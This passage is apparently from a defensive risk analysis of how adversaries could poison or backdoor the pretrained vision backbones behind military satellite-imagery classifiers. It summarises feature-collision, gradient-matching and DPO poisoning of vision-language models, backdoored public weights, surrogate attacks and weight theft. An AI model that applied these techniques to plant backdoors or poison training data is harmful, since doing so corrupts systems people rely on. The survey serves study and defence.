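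A stronger version of the attack drives twelve neurons at once, chosen because their values tend to vary together. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes an earlier attack that used the same general approach, raising activity in the first layers of a pretrained network.

### What sharing the backbone added

Bai and colleagues attacked classifiers built from four networks pretrained on ImageNet (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG11 and VGG19). They retrained only the last layer of each ResNet and the last three layers of each VGG. They trained one set of classifiers on UCM, which has 2,100 aerial images in 21 classes and 0.3-metre pixels, and another on AID, which has 10,000 images in 30 classes and pixels of 0.5 to 8 metres. Much of this imagery is sharp enough to show vehicles, but the labels describe whole scenes, such as airports and car parks. The attack could change each pixel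 value by up to 16 out of 255.

Without the attack, the classifiers were 87–94% accurate. When the attacker used the victim's own backbone, driving one neuron cut accuracy by an average of 63 percentage points on UCM and 70 on AID, and driving twelve cut it by 75 and 80 points. (The paper gives 76 for UCM because of a subtraction error for VGG19.) Choosing the twelve neurons at random worked almost as well as selecting them. The largest drop was ResNet18's on AID, from 89.7% to 5.4%, close to the 3.3% expected from random guessing.

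The researchers then used patterns computed on one network against classifiers built on another. The paper reports average accuracy drops of 43 to 52 points on UCM and 54 to 64 on AID, depending on the attacker's network. These averages are too high because they count the missing same-backbone result as an accuracy of zero. Averaging only the individual results gives drops of 33 to 44 points on UCM and 46 to 59 on AID.

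The table regroups those results for the four networks used as both the attacker's model and the victim's. It shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the attacker drives twelve neurons.

| Network the attacker used | UCM | AID |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own backbone | 75 | 80 |
| Another network of the same family, such as ResNet50 against ResNet18 | 57 | 69 |
| A network of the other family | 36 | 52 |

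Across all the mismatched pairs, accuracy fell by an average of 43 points on UCM and 58 on AID. Using the victim's own backbone therefore increased the drop by about 32 points on UCM and 22 on AID. Compared with using a network of the same family, the increase was only 17 points on UCM and 11 on AID. The AID figures may understate the benefit, since accuracy had little further to fall.

The attack did more than half as much damage when the victim's model had a different backbone from the attacker's. It also worked on two newer designs that the attacker had not used, EfficientNet and MobileNet, reducing their accuracy by an average of 34 points on UCM and 49 on AID. A ministry that hid its choice of backbone, or chose an unusual one, would be only partly protected from this attack.

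All four networks in the table learned from ImageNet, so even the mismatched ones had pretraining data in common. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tried to separate the effects of such similarities by training 60 detectors of faked faces and attacking each one with images computed on the others. Sharing an architecture raised the success rate by 22 points under one type of attack. Under another, the largest effects came from sharing the type of pretraining (21 points) and the training data (19 points). Bai and colleagues' results for mismatched networks may therefore overstate how well an attack would work on a backbone pretrained on very different images.

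### How far this applies to poisoning

The aerial experiment confirms that an attacker with only a public file can control some of the features that a frozen victim computes, even for aerial images the attacker has never seen. A poisoner needs this control, but the experiment did not test whether training on altered images would produce the error the attacker wants.

Bai and colleagues trained every head on clean images and altered only the test images. Unlike a poisoner, an adversary using their method on the launcher would have to add a pattern to the ministry's own picture of it, which probably means breaking into the ministry's systems.

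An adversary hiding a launcher would also have a different aim from Bai and colleagues, who counted any wrong answer as a success. A model that calls the launcher a radar vehicle has made an error but may still alert an analyst. The adversary wants the answer "truck", which requires moving the features to a particular region rather than just away from their original position.

This difference in aims probably explains why knowing the exact weights mattered less to Bai and colleagues than to most poisoners. Bullseye Polytope lost most of its success on an unknown backbone, a much steeper fall than in the table above. Many different changes can spoil a set of features, and a pattern that spoils them in one network may well do so in another. Far fewer changes place a poison correctly relative to its target. The aerial results therefore probably understate how much a shared backbone helps a poisoner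 and overstate what a poisoner could achieve without one.

Another limitation is that VGG and ResNet are convolutional designs from the mid-2010s, far smaller than the largest current backbones. Their general-purpose training is less of a problem, since *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* notes that ImageNet models remain a strong baseline against many Earth-observation models if engineers resize and rescale the images correctly.

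### Newer backbones and fine-tuned victims

Later work found the same weakness in vision transformers. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) altered images, without using the head, so that a public backbone's features pointed as far as possible from their original direction. With a small, frozen DINOv2 backbone, the attack cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1%, almost as low as an attack designed with full knowledge of the head did. It also cut the score of a second head that outlined objects from 81.4 to 11.6.

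*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) describes an attack that used even smaller changes, altering no pixel value by more than 2 on a scale of 255. The attack disturbed both the final features and the way a transformer weighs different parts of an image, and it changed the answers of three public models 97–98% of the time.

Pulfer and colleagues also tested whether the attack still works when the victim tunes the backbone, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They computed the altered images on the public weights and tested them on models that had adapted those weights in different ways. The table gives each model's accuracy under attack, so a low figure means the attack worked.

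| Public backbone | Frozen | LoRA | End-to-end fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA gave almost no protection, while end-to-end fine-tuning removed most of the threat. MAE is the most relevant to Prithvi because both learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The ministry liked LoRA because it takes little compute to adapt a model to unfamiliar places, but these results suggest it leaves the backbone's features close enough to the public version for an attacker to exploit.

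A collision might still be more fragile than this attack. If LoRA shifts every feature slightly, features that the attacker has moved a long way will still be far from their original positions, but a poison whose features had to closely match its target's may no longer match. End-to-end fine-tuning may also protect a ministry less than the table suggests. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, and fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled images would probably change the weights less.

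Attacks on other kinds of system have also exploited public backbones. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used public image encoders from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to fool more than 20 models built on CLIP for four kinds of task. The attack did substantial damage even to models whose image encoder had a different design from the attacker's. An attack can still work better when the attacker's model is more closely related to the target. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) attacked a robot-control model built from a public vision-language model. The robot completed 33–41% of its tasks when the attacker used that direct ancestor to compute the attack, and 44–45% when the attacker used a model with the same language component but a different image encoder. An attack computed on a more distant model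 did little better than a random patch.

Transfer between unrelated backbones is much less consistent than Bai and colleagues' results suggest. Pulfer and colleagues found that it was rare and followed no clear pattern, even among models of different sizes trained by the same method. Their image changes were much fainter than the 16 levels Bai and colleagues allowed, which may partly explain the difference. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), which attacked detectors of AI-generated images, reports a success rate of about 56% between the CLIP and Swin backbones, but only 8–10% when the victim used DINOv2.

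An attacker with many surrogates can do better than these single-surrogate figures. In Mamede and colleagues' tests, the average success rate across surrogates was 7% or 20%, depending on the attack. It rose to 64% when they counted an image as a success if any version of it worked, even without surrogates that shared the victim's architecture or its full training data. But an attacker who cannot test images on the victim's model would not know which version to use.

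### Tests on Earth-observation backbones

Most published robustness tests of Earth-observation backbones examine natural damage to images. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied twelve kinds of corruption, including cloud, haze, blur, noise and rotation, each at five levels of severity, and measured the effect on six tasks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines shifts in the data and whether models' stated confidence is reliable.

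On AID, the same scenes Bai and colleagues used, corruption lowered average accuracy by 3.9 to 29.4 points. Backbones trained by filling in hidden parts of images did worst at this task. SatMAE++, for example, fell from 91.4% to 67.5% on average, and to 29.4% under motion blur. The larger version of RemoteCLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, fell only from 95.5% to 90.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that filling in pixels makes a model sensitive to local detail, whereas matching images to text teaches it broader concepts. Prithvi was not in this comparison, but it was also trained by filling in hidden parts of images, which puts it in the more fragile group.

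Random noise alone reduced the accuracy of another model, RVSA, from 84.6% to 32.5%. This 52-point loss is close to the one Bai and colleagues' attack caused on AID with a mismatched backbone. They did not report results for random noise of the same strength, so some of the damage they measured across backbones may reflect general fragility rather than a weakness the backbones share.

This fragility can also hurt a poisoner. If ordinary motion blur changes a backbone's outputs so much, a slight blur in the ministry's photograph may undo a collision. An attacker with the exact weights can calculate the effect of a given blur, but can't predict which blur will occur.

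Deliberate attacks on Earth-observation backbones began to appear in 2026. *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on systems that match a satellite image to written descriptions and pass the best matches to a chatbot. The method, CloudWeb, overlays artificial cloud and haze on the image and uses the backbone's weights to adjust the overlay until the system retrieves descriptions of bad weather. With the GeoRSCLIP backbone, the share of images with a weather description among the top five matches rose from 0.7% to 43.3%.

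CloudWeb compares clouds tuned to the backbone with similar untuned clouds, which helps isolate what access to the weights contributed. On GeoRSCLIP, the untuned clouds produced a weather description for 16.4% of images, and tuning added 27 points. On RemoteCLIP, which has the same architecture, tuning raised the figure only from 6.4% to 8.6%. Access to the exact weights can evidently help an attacker a lot or very little, depending on how the backbone was trained. Producing a weather description was also an easy goal, since clouds already resemble bad weather.

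Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoThreat*, pursued a harder goal, closer to feature collision. They altered one aerial scene until its features resembled those of a second scene, using five public CLIP encoders at once and changing pixel values by up to 16. They then asked other models to describe the result. Two chatbots specialised in satellite images, GeoChat and TEOChat, gave descriptions that fitted the second scene 71–75% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, whose weights are private, did so in 50–71% of attempts. An older method using a single CLIP encoder never exceeded 21% on GeoChat.

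GeoThreat therefore weakens the objection that attacks through public encoders can cause only arbitrary errors. It also shows that a match between the features of two aerial scenes can carry over to models the attacker did not use. But the scenes showed broad types of land cover, which may be easier to imitate than a particular vehicle. The attack also changed images when the model was in use, not during training.

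There appears to be no published attack of this kind on Prithvi, Clay or TerraMind, although Pulfer and colleagues' method needs only a backbone's weights and some images. Their success against MAE suggests that a frozen Prithvi would also be vulnerable, but only a direct test could confirm this, because Prithvi's six spectral bands and 30-metre pixels make it quite different from a model trained on photographs.

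## Poisoning experiments that start from public weights

Researchers have also used public weights to compute poisoned training data, which is closer to the ministry's problem than altering the images a finished model receives. In these experiments, the attacker usually has the same pretrained model as the victim. The victim either freezes that model or fine-tunes it, so the results provide some evidence about whether a poison still works after the weights change.

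### Feature matching on a frozen backbone

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, downloaded a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by self-supervision. It had learned, without labels, to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture. They froze this backbone and trained a linear head on CIFAR-10, and the resulting classifier labelled 93.0% of test pictures correctly. They then tried to lower that accuracy by adding 1,500 poisoned pictures to the 50,000 training pictures, an increase of 3%.

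Their most effective method, feature matching, starts from head weights that classify only about half of the test pictures correctly. The attacker calculates features for the poisons that would make training settle on those weights. Training stops changing the head when all the examples' pushes on its weights cancel out, so the poisons' combined push has to be equal and opposite to that of the clean pictures. With 1,500 poisons and 50,000 clean pictures, each poison has to push about 33 times as hard as a clean picture does on average. The attacker then looks for a picture with the calculated features by minimising Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision formula, using those features in place of the target's. The base is an ordinary training picture, and the poison keeps its label.

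Finding suitable pictures is the hardest step. When the researchers put the calculated features straight into the training data, which a real attacker could hardly do, accuracy fell to 50.0%. With actual pictures and β at 0.25, it fell only to 71.5%, so turning features into pictures lost half of the effect. A smaller β allows larger changes to the pixels, and at 0.1 accuracy fell to 59.6%. But in a similar test with a smaller network, the researchers found that people could easily pick out the poisons made at 0.1.

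At β = 0.25, 181 of the 1,500 poisons had pixel values outside the range of clean pictures. Removing them raised accuracy to 85.8%, so 12% of the poisons had caused two-thirds of the drop in accuracy. At β = 0.1, the same check removed 274 poisons and accuracy recovered to 86.4%. This simple check therefore eliminated the whole advantage of making the poisons more visible.

With the extreme poisons removed, the loss was similar for a vision transformer (6.3 points), a CLIP image encoder (7.1 points) and the ResNet-50 (7.2 points). It reached 15.3 points on PatchCamelyon, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes. Lu and colleagues suggest that poisoning is easier when the new images differ sharply from those used in pretraining. If so, a ministry that adapted an ImageNet network to overhead imagery would be more vulnerable than the CIFAR-10 results imply. However, one medical dataset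 is weak evidence for this.

This attack lowers overall accuracy but does not control which pictures the model gets wrong or how it labels them, so an adversary could not use it to make the model classify a particular launcher as a truck. A ministry might also notice the seven-point loss when it tested the model. The attacker in this experiment also knew the victim's training pictures, which the ministry would keep private.

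### Correct preference pairs that teach a wrong answer

In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poisoned vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. They did this during direct preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which a model learns which of two answers is better. They assume that the attacker has white-box access to the starting model, since anyone can download its weights, and contributes some of the training examples.

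Each example consists of a picture, a question and two answers, one of them marked as better. Training minimises

−log σ(0.1m), where m = log(p⁺/p₀⁺) − log(p⁻/p₀⁻).

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the model currently gives the better and the worse answer, and p₀⁺ and p₀⁻ are the starting model's probabilities for the same answers. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result gets smaller as the model favours the better answer more strongly than it did at the start.

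One poisoned example is a photograph of a blue car with a question about the car's colour. The better answer is "blue" and the worse one is "red", so a human checker would find nothing wrong with it. The attacker changes the photograph's pixel values by at most 8 out of 255, choosing the changes so that training on this example also pushes the model towards answering "blue" for red cars. The attacker calculates these changes with a form of gradient matching, a method Geiping and colleagues used against networks trained from scratch. The attack depends on these calculated changes, because when the researchers used random changes under the same limit, the model gave the wrong answer at most 2.5% of the time.

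The victim model trained on 12,283 clean pairs plus the poisons, so a 2% share of poisons is about 246 pairs. The researchers measured success on 200 unaltered pictures per task that they had not used to compute the poisons. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-2B, a public model with about two billion weights, and for three other models trained on poisons computed for it.

| Wrong answer the attacker wants | Share of poisoned pairs | Success on Qwen3-VL-2B | Success of feature collision on Qwen3-VL-2B | Success on three other models |
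|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump is Joe Biden | 2% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 12.5–20.5% |
| A red car is blue | 5% | 66.5% | 1.8% | 15–18.5% |
| A red traffic light is green | 2% | 98.0% | 2.2% | 41–59% |

The poisoned model still answered correctly for 86–98% of pictures of Biden, blue cars and green lights. Pairs in which the attacker had openly swapped the better and worse answers succeeded 64–98.5% of the time, and the correctly marked pairs worked about as well.

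The attack changed the model's answer for a whole category of pictures, whereas most targeted poisoning aims at a single picture. An adversary using it would not need to predict the exact view of the launcher if it had enough pictures of that type of launcher to compute the poisons. Jian and Yang used 232 to 277 target pictures per task, and the launcher's owner could easily take that many.

Two features of the experiment made the attacker's job easier than it would be against the ministry. First, the attacker wrote the question and supplied both answers, whereas the ministry's analysts write their own labels. Second, the clean pairs were general descriptions and yes-or-no questions about which objects were present. Few of them can have taught the model to tell a red car from a blue one, so little in the clean data counteracted the poisons. A ministry's training set would contain correctly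 labelled launchers, and correctly labelled examples gave some protection in Aghakhani and colleagues' tests.

The last column of the table shows how much less effective the attack is without the right weights, although the paper does not give the share of poisoned pairs in those tests. One of the three other models, Qwen3-VL-8B, is a larger version of the attacker's own. Poisons computed on the larger model's own weights succeeded against it 86.0% of the time on one task, while those computed on the smaller model succeeded 15–42% of the time across all three tasks. The attack was evidently much weaker without the exact weights, even though the two models share a developer and a model family.

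Jian and Yang tested several defences on Qwen3-VL-2B. Randomly resizing or cropping the poisoned pictures before training meant the attacker needed more poisons, but the Trump task still reached about 90% success with a 3% share of poisons, and the traffic-light task came close with 4%. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, largely stopped the red-car attack but not the other two. Filters that flag pictures with unusual features were nearly useless. When the best one discarded 10% of the training pictures, it caught 12.9% of the poisons, compared with an expected 10% for random removal.

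### Whether the poison outlasts the starting weights

Lu and colleagues tested feature matching only on frozen backbones, where the attacker's calculations stay exact throughout training. In Jian and Yang's experiment, the victim fine-tuned the model with rank-64 LoRA for two passes through the data, and the poisons still worked. In a longer run with an 8% share of poisons, the attack's success rate held steady through five passes on two tasks and declined moderately on the red-car task. This is good evidence that a poison computed on public weights can survive LoRA on a current model. However, training was gentle, with very small steps, and the paper lists the types of layer that LoRA modified but does not specify whether any were in the image backbone. If the image backbone stayed frozen, the attacker's calculations would have been more accurate than against a ministry that adapted it.

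Feature collision did badly in the same experiment, even though the attacker had the exact starting weights. Jian and Yang think this is because answers in words draw finer distinctions than class labels do. They did not test collision on a completely frozen model, so LoRA may have undone the collisions, or the method may never have suited the task. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DP^2-VL*, also doubt that changes designed for one picture at a time can withstand fine-tuning. They wanted to stop strangers from tuning a vision-language model to recognise someone from private photographs. Their method shifts the features of every photograph in the set away from their normal position, and they report that this spoils later LoRA tuning on several public models.

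Gradient matching probably survives fine-tuning better because it targets the direction of training and does not depend on the features staying fixed. Han and colleagues found that it succeeded in 75–100% of attempts against networks trained from scratch, where the attacker knew the architecture and training procedure but not the final weights.

Research on "unlearnable" images provides more evidence. People alter these images before publishing them so that a model trained on them performs badly. The methods usually add faint patterns to every training picture, and the model learns to recognise the patterns instead of the objects. Lu and colleagues tested an older method on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 18.9% for a network trained from scratch, to 66.1% for one fine-tuned end to end from pretrained weights, and only to 85.2% for a frozen backbone with a new head.

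Freezing the backbone therefore protected the victim from unlearnable images, but it helps an attacker who uses feature collision. Feature collision exploits a response the backbone already has, while unlearnable images work only if the backbone learns a new one, which freezing prevents. A ministry worried about a single launcher has more reason to fear feature collision, because unlearnable images require altering the whole training set, and an outsider who stages a few scenes cannot do that.

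Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, traced the protection to the backbone's early layers. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on unlearnable images while freezing different parts of it. With one type of added pattern, accuracy was 79.3% when the first two of the network's four blocks were frozen and 12.4% when the last two were. They argue that the early layers respond to the shapes and textures of natural images and filter out patterns that do not resemble them. A staged scene contains only real objects, so this filtering should not remove it, but it could still fail as a poison.

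Wang and colleagues could partly overcome the protection by computing the patterns on the victim's own pretrained weights. But patterns computed on one set of ImageNet weights worked poorly on networks that started from other weights.

Full fine-tuning is not a reliable defence either. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every layer of ImageNet-pretrained networks on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. A ResNet-18 reached 84.1% accuracy when fine-tuned on clean pictures and 23–83% on pictures altered with six earlier methods. Their own method, BAIT, cut accuracy to 14.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Across this and three other convolutional networks, accuracy under BAIT was between 14% and 22%.

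BAIT starts from a pretrained model, simulates several steps of the victim's fine-tuning, then adjusts the added patterns according to how the model has changed. Public weights make this possible for the ministry's adversary, who could fine-tune its own copies of the backbone on similar pictures and look for a poison that works on most of them, instead of assuming that the weights will stay fixed. BAIT shows that simulating fine-tuning can overcome end-to-end fine-tuning when the attacker alters all the data and wants only to ruin the model. None of these experiments on unlearnable images tests the harder question of whether it would work with a few poisons and one chosen target.

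### LoRA rank and newer networks

LoRA's rank, which sets the size of its additions to the model, also seems to affect vulnerability to poisoning. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks? (2025)* compared ranks from 4 to 512. Low ranks made models more vulnerable to poisoning that lowers overall performance, while high ranks made them more vulnerable to backdoors, so no rank was safest against both. The study did not test poisoning aimed at a single image.

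Backdoors can also enter newer image networks through fine-tuning data. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor whose trigger is generated by a formula. After full fine-tuning on poisoned data from 100 ImageNet classes, the trigger worked 82.1% of the time on ResNet-50, 84.5% on ConvNeXt and 79.2% on Swin, a type of vision transformer. A ministry might choose a general network such as ConvNeXt for sharp overhead images. But all three networks were already pretrained on ImageNet, so this fine-tuning probably changed them less than fine-tuning on aerial images would.

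### Aerial images and a tampered backbone

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), the experiment closest to the ministry's imagery, puts the attack in the public weights instead of the training data. The attacker publishes a backbone with a hidden backdoor, and the victim fine-tunes it on clean images. To build the backdoor, the attacker first simulates the fine-tuning to find a trigger that will work afterwards, then trains the backbone to respond to that trigger while also learning the genuine task. Finally, the attacker suppresses the response so that the published model appears normal, but the victim's fine-tuning restores it.

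In the aerial test, the attacker used scenes from RESISC45, and the victim fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet-50 on UCM, the smaller of the two collections in Bai and colleagues' experiment. Adding the trigger changed the model's classification to "parking lot" for 87.5% of scenes from other classes, compared with 17.9% for the best earlier attack of this type. The fine-tuned model classified 89.0% of ordinary scenes correctly, about as many as the models in the comparison.

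Jin and colleagues found that a backdoor in a model trained on one aerial dataset can survive full fine-tuning on another, but their attacker has to persuade the victim to download the tampered model. A ministry that downloaded Prithvi from NASA's official page would face this risk only if someone had altered that copy.

The backbones in this aerial test were trained on ordinary photographs. None of the experiments above poisoned a model built on Prithvi, DINOv3's satellite version or any other Earth-observation backbone, and none used aerial training images to make a model misclassify one chosen target.

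## Private and national backbones: what withholding the weights changes

A ministry can keep an attacker from getting a copy of its starting model by using a private backbone, whose weights the ministry or its supplier withholds. A private backbone that a state builds or controls is called sovereign. But even when the weights are secret, the model's design, its training images or an earlier version may be public, and each of these helps an attacker build a surrogate.

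### Four arrangements

The table matches four ways of holding a backbone with the closest published poisoning results. The percentages are Bullseye Polytope's success rates against frozen backbones.

| Arrangement | What the attacker knows about the backbone | Best surrogate | Nearest published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public: public weights, unchanged | Everything | The same file | 85% with the exact backbone |
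| Adapted: public weights, further pretrained in private | The starting weights and the design | The public file, or copies the attacker adapts in a similar way | No direct test; probably between 10% and 85% |
| Rebuilt: private weights, published method, public images | The method and the images | Networks the attacker trains by the same method | 10% with one surrogate, 42.5% with 18 |
| Fully private: weights, method and images all withheld | Very little | Public backbones for similar images | 6–9% with one surrogate, 20–25% with 18 |

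Matching the results to the arrangements is an inference. The experiments used small photographs, and the experiments with 18 surrogates allowed larger pixel changes, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the order of risk.

The ministry adapts a public backbone by continuing to pretrain it on private images. For Prithvi, this means more of the same gap-filling training, which requires no labels. IBM Research reports that engineers did this with Prithvi for the UK and Ireland, and that it improved local uses such as flood detection.

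How well this protects the ministry depends on how much the features change. In the earlier example, a backbone computed s + 40n, and a truck picture with the pattern n at a strength of 0.1 scored 4, the same as a launcher. If further pretraining reduced the coefficient from 40 to 30, that truck would score 3, still closer to a launcher's 4 than to a clean truck's 0. If it reduced the coefficient to 5, the truck would score 0.5 and no longer collide with the launcher.

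An attacker can prepare for the changes private training makes by adapting several copies of the public model and computing a poison that works on all of them. Jin and colleagues designed their backdoor trigger this way. A trigger designed on one simulated fine-tuned model was unreliable, and adding more models helped, but the benefit had largely levelled off by five. They had also tampered with the starting weights, so this is only indirect evidence that a poisoner could anticipate private training. CLIP was harder to attack than ResNet-50, and they suspect this is because fine-tuning shifts CLIP's features more. If so, the same amount of private training would protect some backbones better than others.

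Rebuilding a backbone by a published method is practical. IBM and its partners used Prithvi's architecture to build an ocean model, Granite-Geospatial-Ocean, and IBM has released a large training collection called TerraMesh. But an adversary can use the same materials. The ministry's main remaining secrets would be the random starting weights and the order of the training images. The smaller Prithvi took 21,000 GPU-hours to train. At that rate, 18 surrogates would take 378,000 GPU-hours, or about eight days on 2,000 GPUs, which some states could afford.

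### Closed models for governments

Google's Earth AI imagery models are a closed option already available to defence customers. In February 2026 the satellite-imagery company Vantor (2026) announced it could install them on air-gapped government networks, which have no connection to the internet, and retrain them there on a customer's own images. The models can find objects from a typed description and retrieve similar-looking objects from large collections. Vantor combines them with an archive that includes images with 30-centimetre pixels, in which a 12-by-3-metre launcher would cover about 400 pixels. Vantor does not disclose the models' architecture, training images or accuracy in the announcement.

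SATIM, the Polish radar-analysis company, also lets intelligence services retrain its models on their own radar images without exposing those images, according to Intelligence Online's *SATIM autorise les services à entraîner son IA d'imagerie satellitaire SAR* (2026).

Both offers keep the customer's images private, but several customers may start from the same supplier's model. An adversary who obtained that model from one customer would know the others' starting weights, just as if those customers had adapted a public backbone. This is an inference. A supplier could avoid the problem by training a separate model for each customer.

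ExecutiveGov's *NGA Expands Access to Commercial Vendors for Satellite Data, AI Analytics* reports that Brett Markham, deputy director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said the agency increasingly buys data and analysis from companies instead of developing systems itself. An agency that buys finished analysis may not choose the backbone, or even know which one the supplier used.

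In The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Modeling the Earth with AI is Now a Strategic Intelligence Imperative*, Mark Munsell argues that the United States should train a national model on everything NGA holds, including optical, radar and thermal images, maps and millions of written intelligence reports. The model would describe every location on Earth with 64 or more numbers, following the approach of Google's AlphaEarth. A radar image of a T-72 tank, a photograph of one and a report mentioning one would all receive nearly the same numbers. The weights and data would presumably be secret, but Munsell has named the design he wants to follow, and that design is public.

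The mix of sensors might protect such a model from staged scenes more than secrecy would. Munsell expects the model to recognise air-defence sites that are camouflaged in optical images, because radar and thermal images would reveal them. An adversary staging a truck to poison the model might have to make it resemble a launcher in all three kinds of image and still have analysts label it a truck.

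### Pretraining together without pooling images

A state with too few images could pretrain a backbone with its allies. *Towards Privacy-preserved Pre-training of Remote Sensing Foundation Models with Federated Mutual-guidance Learning* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes FedSense, a method for institutions that cannot share their images. It uses federated learning, in which participants exchange model weights instead of data.

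In each round, a central server sends the current weights to the institutions. Each institution trains the model on its own unlabelled images and returns the changes. The server then averages the resulting models, giving more influence to institutions with more images:

Θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₘθₘ

Here θ₁ is the list of weights from institution 1, and p₁ is that institution's share of all the images. Suppose one institution has 90,000 images and another has 10,000, and a weight is 0.50 in the first institution's model and 0.70 in the second's. The combined value is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.52. The main experiments ran for 100 rounds.

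Institutions with different sensors and regions tend to update the weights in different directions. To limit this, FedSense gives every institution a copy of the same general-purpose encoder, such as one pretrained on ImageNet, and trains each institution's model to produce features that point in a similar direction to the encoder's. The server also runs the institutions' models on public satellite images and adjusts the combined model so that its similarity scores between images match theirs.

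The researchers simulated ten institutions using separate datasets with pixel sizes from 0.25 to 25 metres. They then fine-tuned the finished backbone on several tasks, for which higher scores are better.

| Pretraining | Scene type (RESISC45) | Land cover (LoveDA) | Object detection (DIOR-R) | Change detection (LEVIR-CD+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.09 | 42.83 | 46.86 | 66.40 |
| ImageNet photographs | 94.45 | 51.52 | 64.37 | 72.34 |
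| FedSense, 2 institutions, 80,000 images | 94.50 | 51.56 | 64.43 | 72.44 |
| FedSense, 10 institutions, 800,000 images | 96.33 | 52.74 | 65.51 | 73.21 |

Two institutions working together gained at most 0.1 points over a publicly available model pretrained on ImageNet, while ten gained 0.9 to 1.9 points. A network seven times as large added another 1.2 to 3.3 points, so on most tasks a small alliance might gain more from a bigger model than from more partners. Compressing each transmitted change from 32 bits to 1 lowered accuracy on RESISC45 only from 96.33% to 96.01%, so bandwidth was not a serious obstacle.

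FedSense protects the images better than it protects the model. Each participating institution receives the full weights repeatedly during training, so an adversary could steal them from any participant. The shared encoder may also help an attacker if it is public, because training then pushes the private features towards features that the attacker can compute. The experiments did not test how well attacks would transfer from that encoder to the finished model.

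### How the secret can get out

Withholding a backbone's weights prevents an attacker from testing an attack on the backbone itself. When the weights are public, the attacker can try thousands of simulated scenes on a computer and stage one only after it has worked repeatedly. Without them, the attacker can test only on surrogate models and may never find out whether the real attack worked.

This protection depends heavily on the weights staying secret. Suppose, as in the table of arrangements, that an attack succeeds 85% of the time with the exact weights and 10% of the time with a single surrogate. If the adversary steals the weights with probability q and otherwise uses a surrogate, the overall success rate is 85q + 10(1 − q) per cent, which is 25% when q is 0.2 and 47.5% when q is 0.5. Once q is above about 0.11, theft accounts for more of the expected successes than surrogates do. Nobody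 has published an estimate of q for a military backbone, but every extra copy raises it, whether on a customer's network, a satellite or a drone. An enemy that captured a drone could extract whatever model it carried, though that model would only be a surrogate if engineers had distilled it from the main backbone.

The attack also depends on timing, because the adversary has to steal the weights before designing the scene, and the ministry has to be using the same weights when it trains on the resulting images. A ministry could periodically retrain its backbone from a new random start, so that old poisons would work only if they transferred to the new one. It would also have to retrain its heads and recompute any stored features. This defence is inferred from the transfer experiments, and no one appears to have tested it.

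An adversary can also approximate a model from its outputs. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, six Chinese companies sent millions of requests to American language models and used the answers to train their own. The same approach might work on AlphaEarth, whose features are publicly available, as Munsell notes. An adversary could train a network to predict those features from public satellite images, then use it to estimate the features of a planned scene.

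A military classifier is much harder to copy this way because an adversary cannot send it pictures and collect the outputs. Watching which decoys draw fire would give the adversary only a few clues. Stolen features and the matching images would be far more useful.

Sharing one private backbone across many military programmes recreates part of the problem with public backbones. Munsell wants the national model to track enemy equipment, find underground facilities and warn of unusual activity. One stolen copy of its weights would help an adversary attack the models used for all of these tasks. Each programme could reduce the risk by continuing the pretraining separately, so that weights stolen from one would only approximately match the others'.

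### Whether separate backbones learn the same features

Secrecy offers less protection if separately trained backbones learn much the same features. Comparing them is not straightforward, because feature 7 in one model has no particular connection with feature 7 in another. One solution is the comparison that FedSense's server makes between models. Each model computes features for the same set of pictures, which form a table Z with one row per picture. The server then calculates

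S = ZZᵀ / ‖Z‖

where Zᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped and ‖Z‖ is its overall size. Each entry in S measures how alike the model considers two of the pictures. Renumbering or rotating the features leaves S unchanged, so two models with the same S agree on which pictures are alike, even if their individual features look unrelated.

FedSense's results suggest that models trained apart can diverge considerably. In one test, the institutions trained separately for 100 passes through their data, and the server combined their models only at the end. The combined model scored 3 to 4 points below the ImageNet model on land cover, object detection and change detection. This is weak evidence that the models learned different features, though, because averaging the weights of two models can produce a poor one even if both represent images in similar ways.

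How well attacks transfer between models is another indirect measure of the models' similarity, and the results described earlier are mixed. A rebuilt backbone shares its architecture, training data and type of pretraining with the attacker's surrogates. Mamede and colleagues' results suggest that all three can help an attack transfer, so hiding only the weights probably protects a backbone less than hiding these as well.

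Two backbones that agree perfectly on ordinary pictures can still respond differently to a digital poison. In the earlier example, the backbones s + 40n and s + 40m agreed on the score of every clean picture, so S would be the same for both. But a truck picture with the n pattern collided with a launcher on only one of them.

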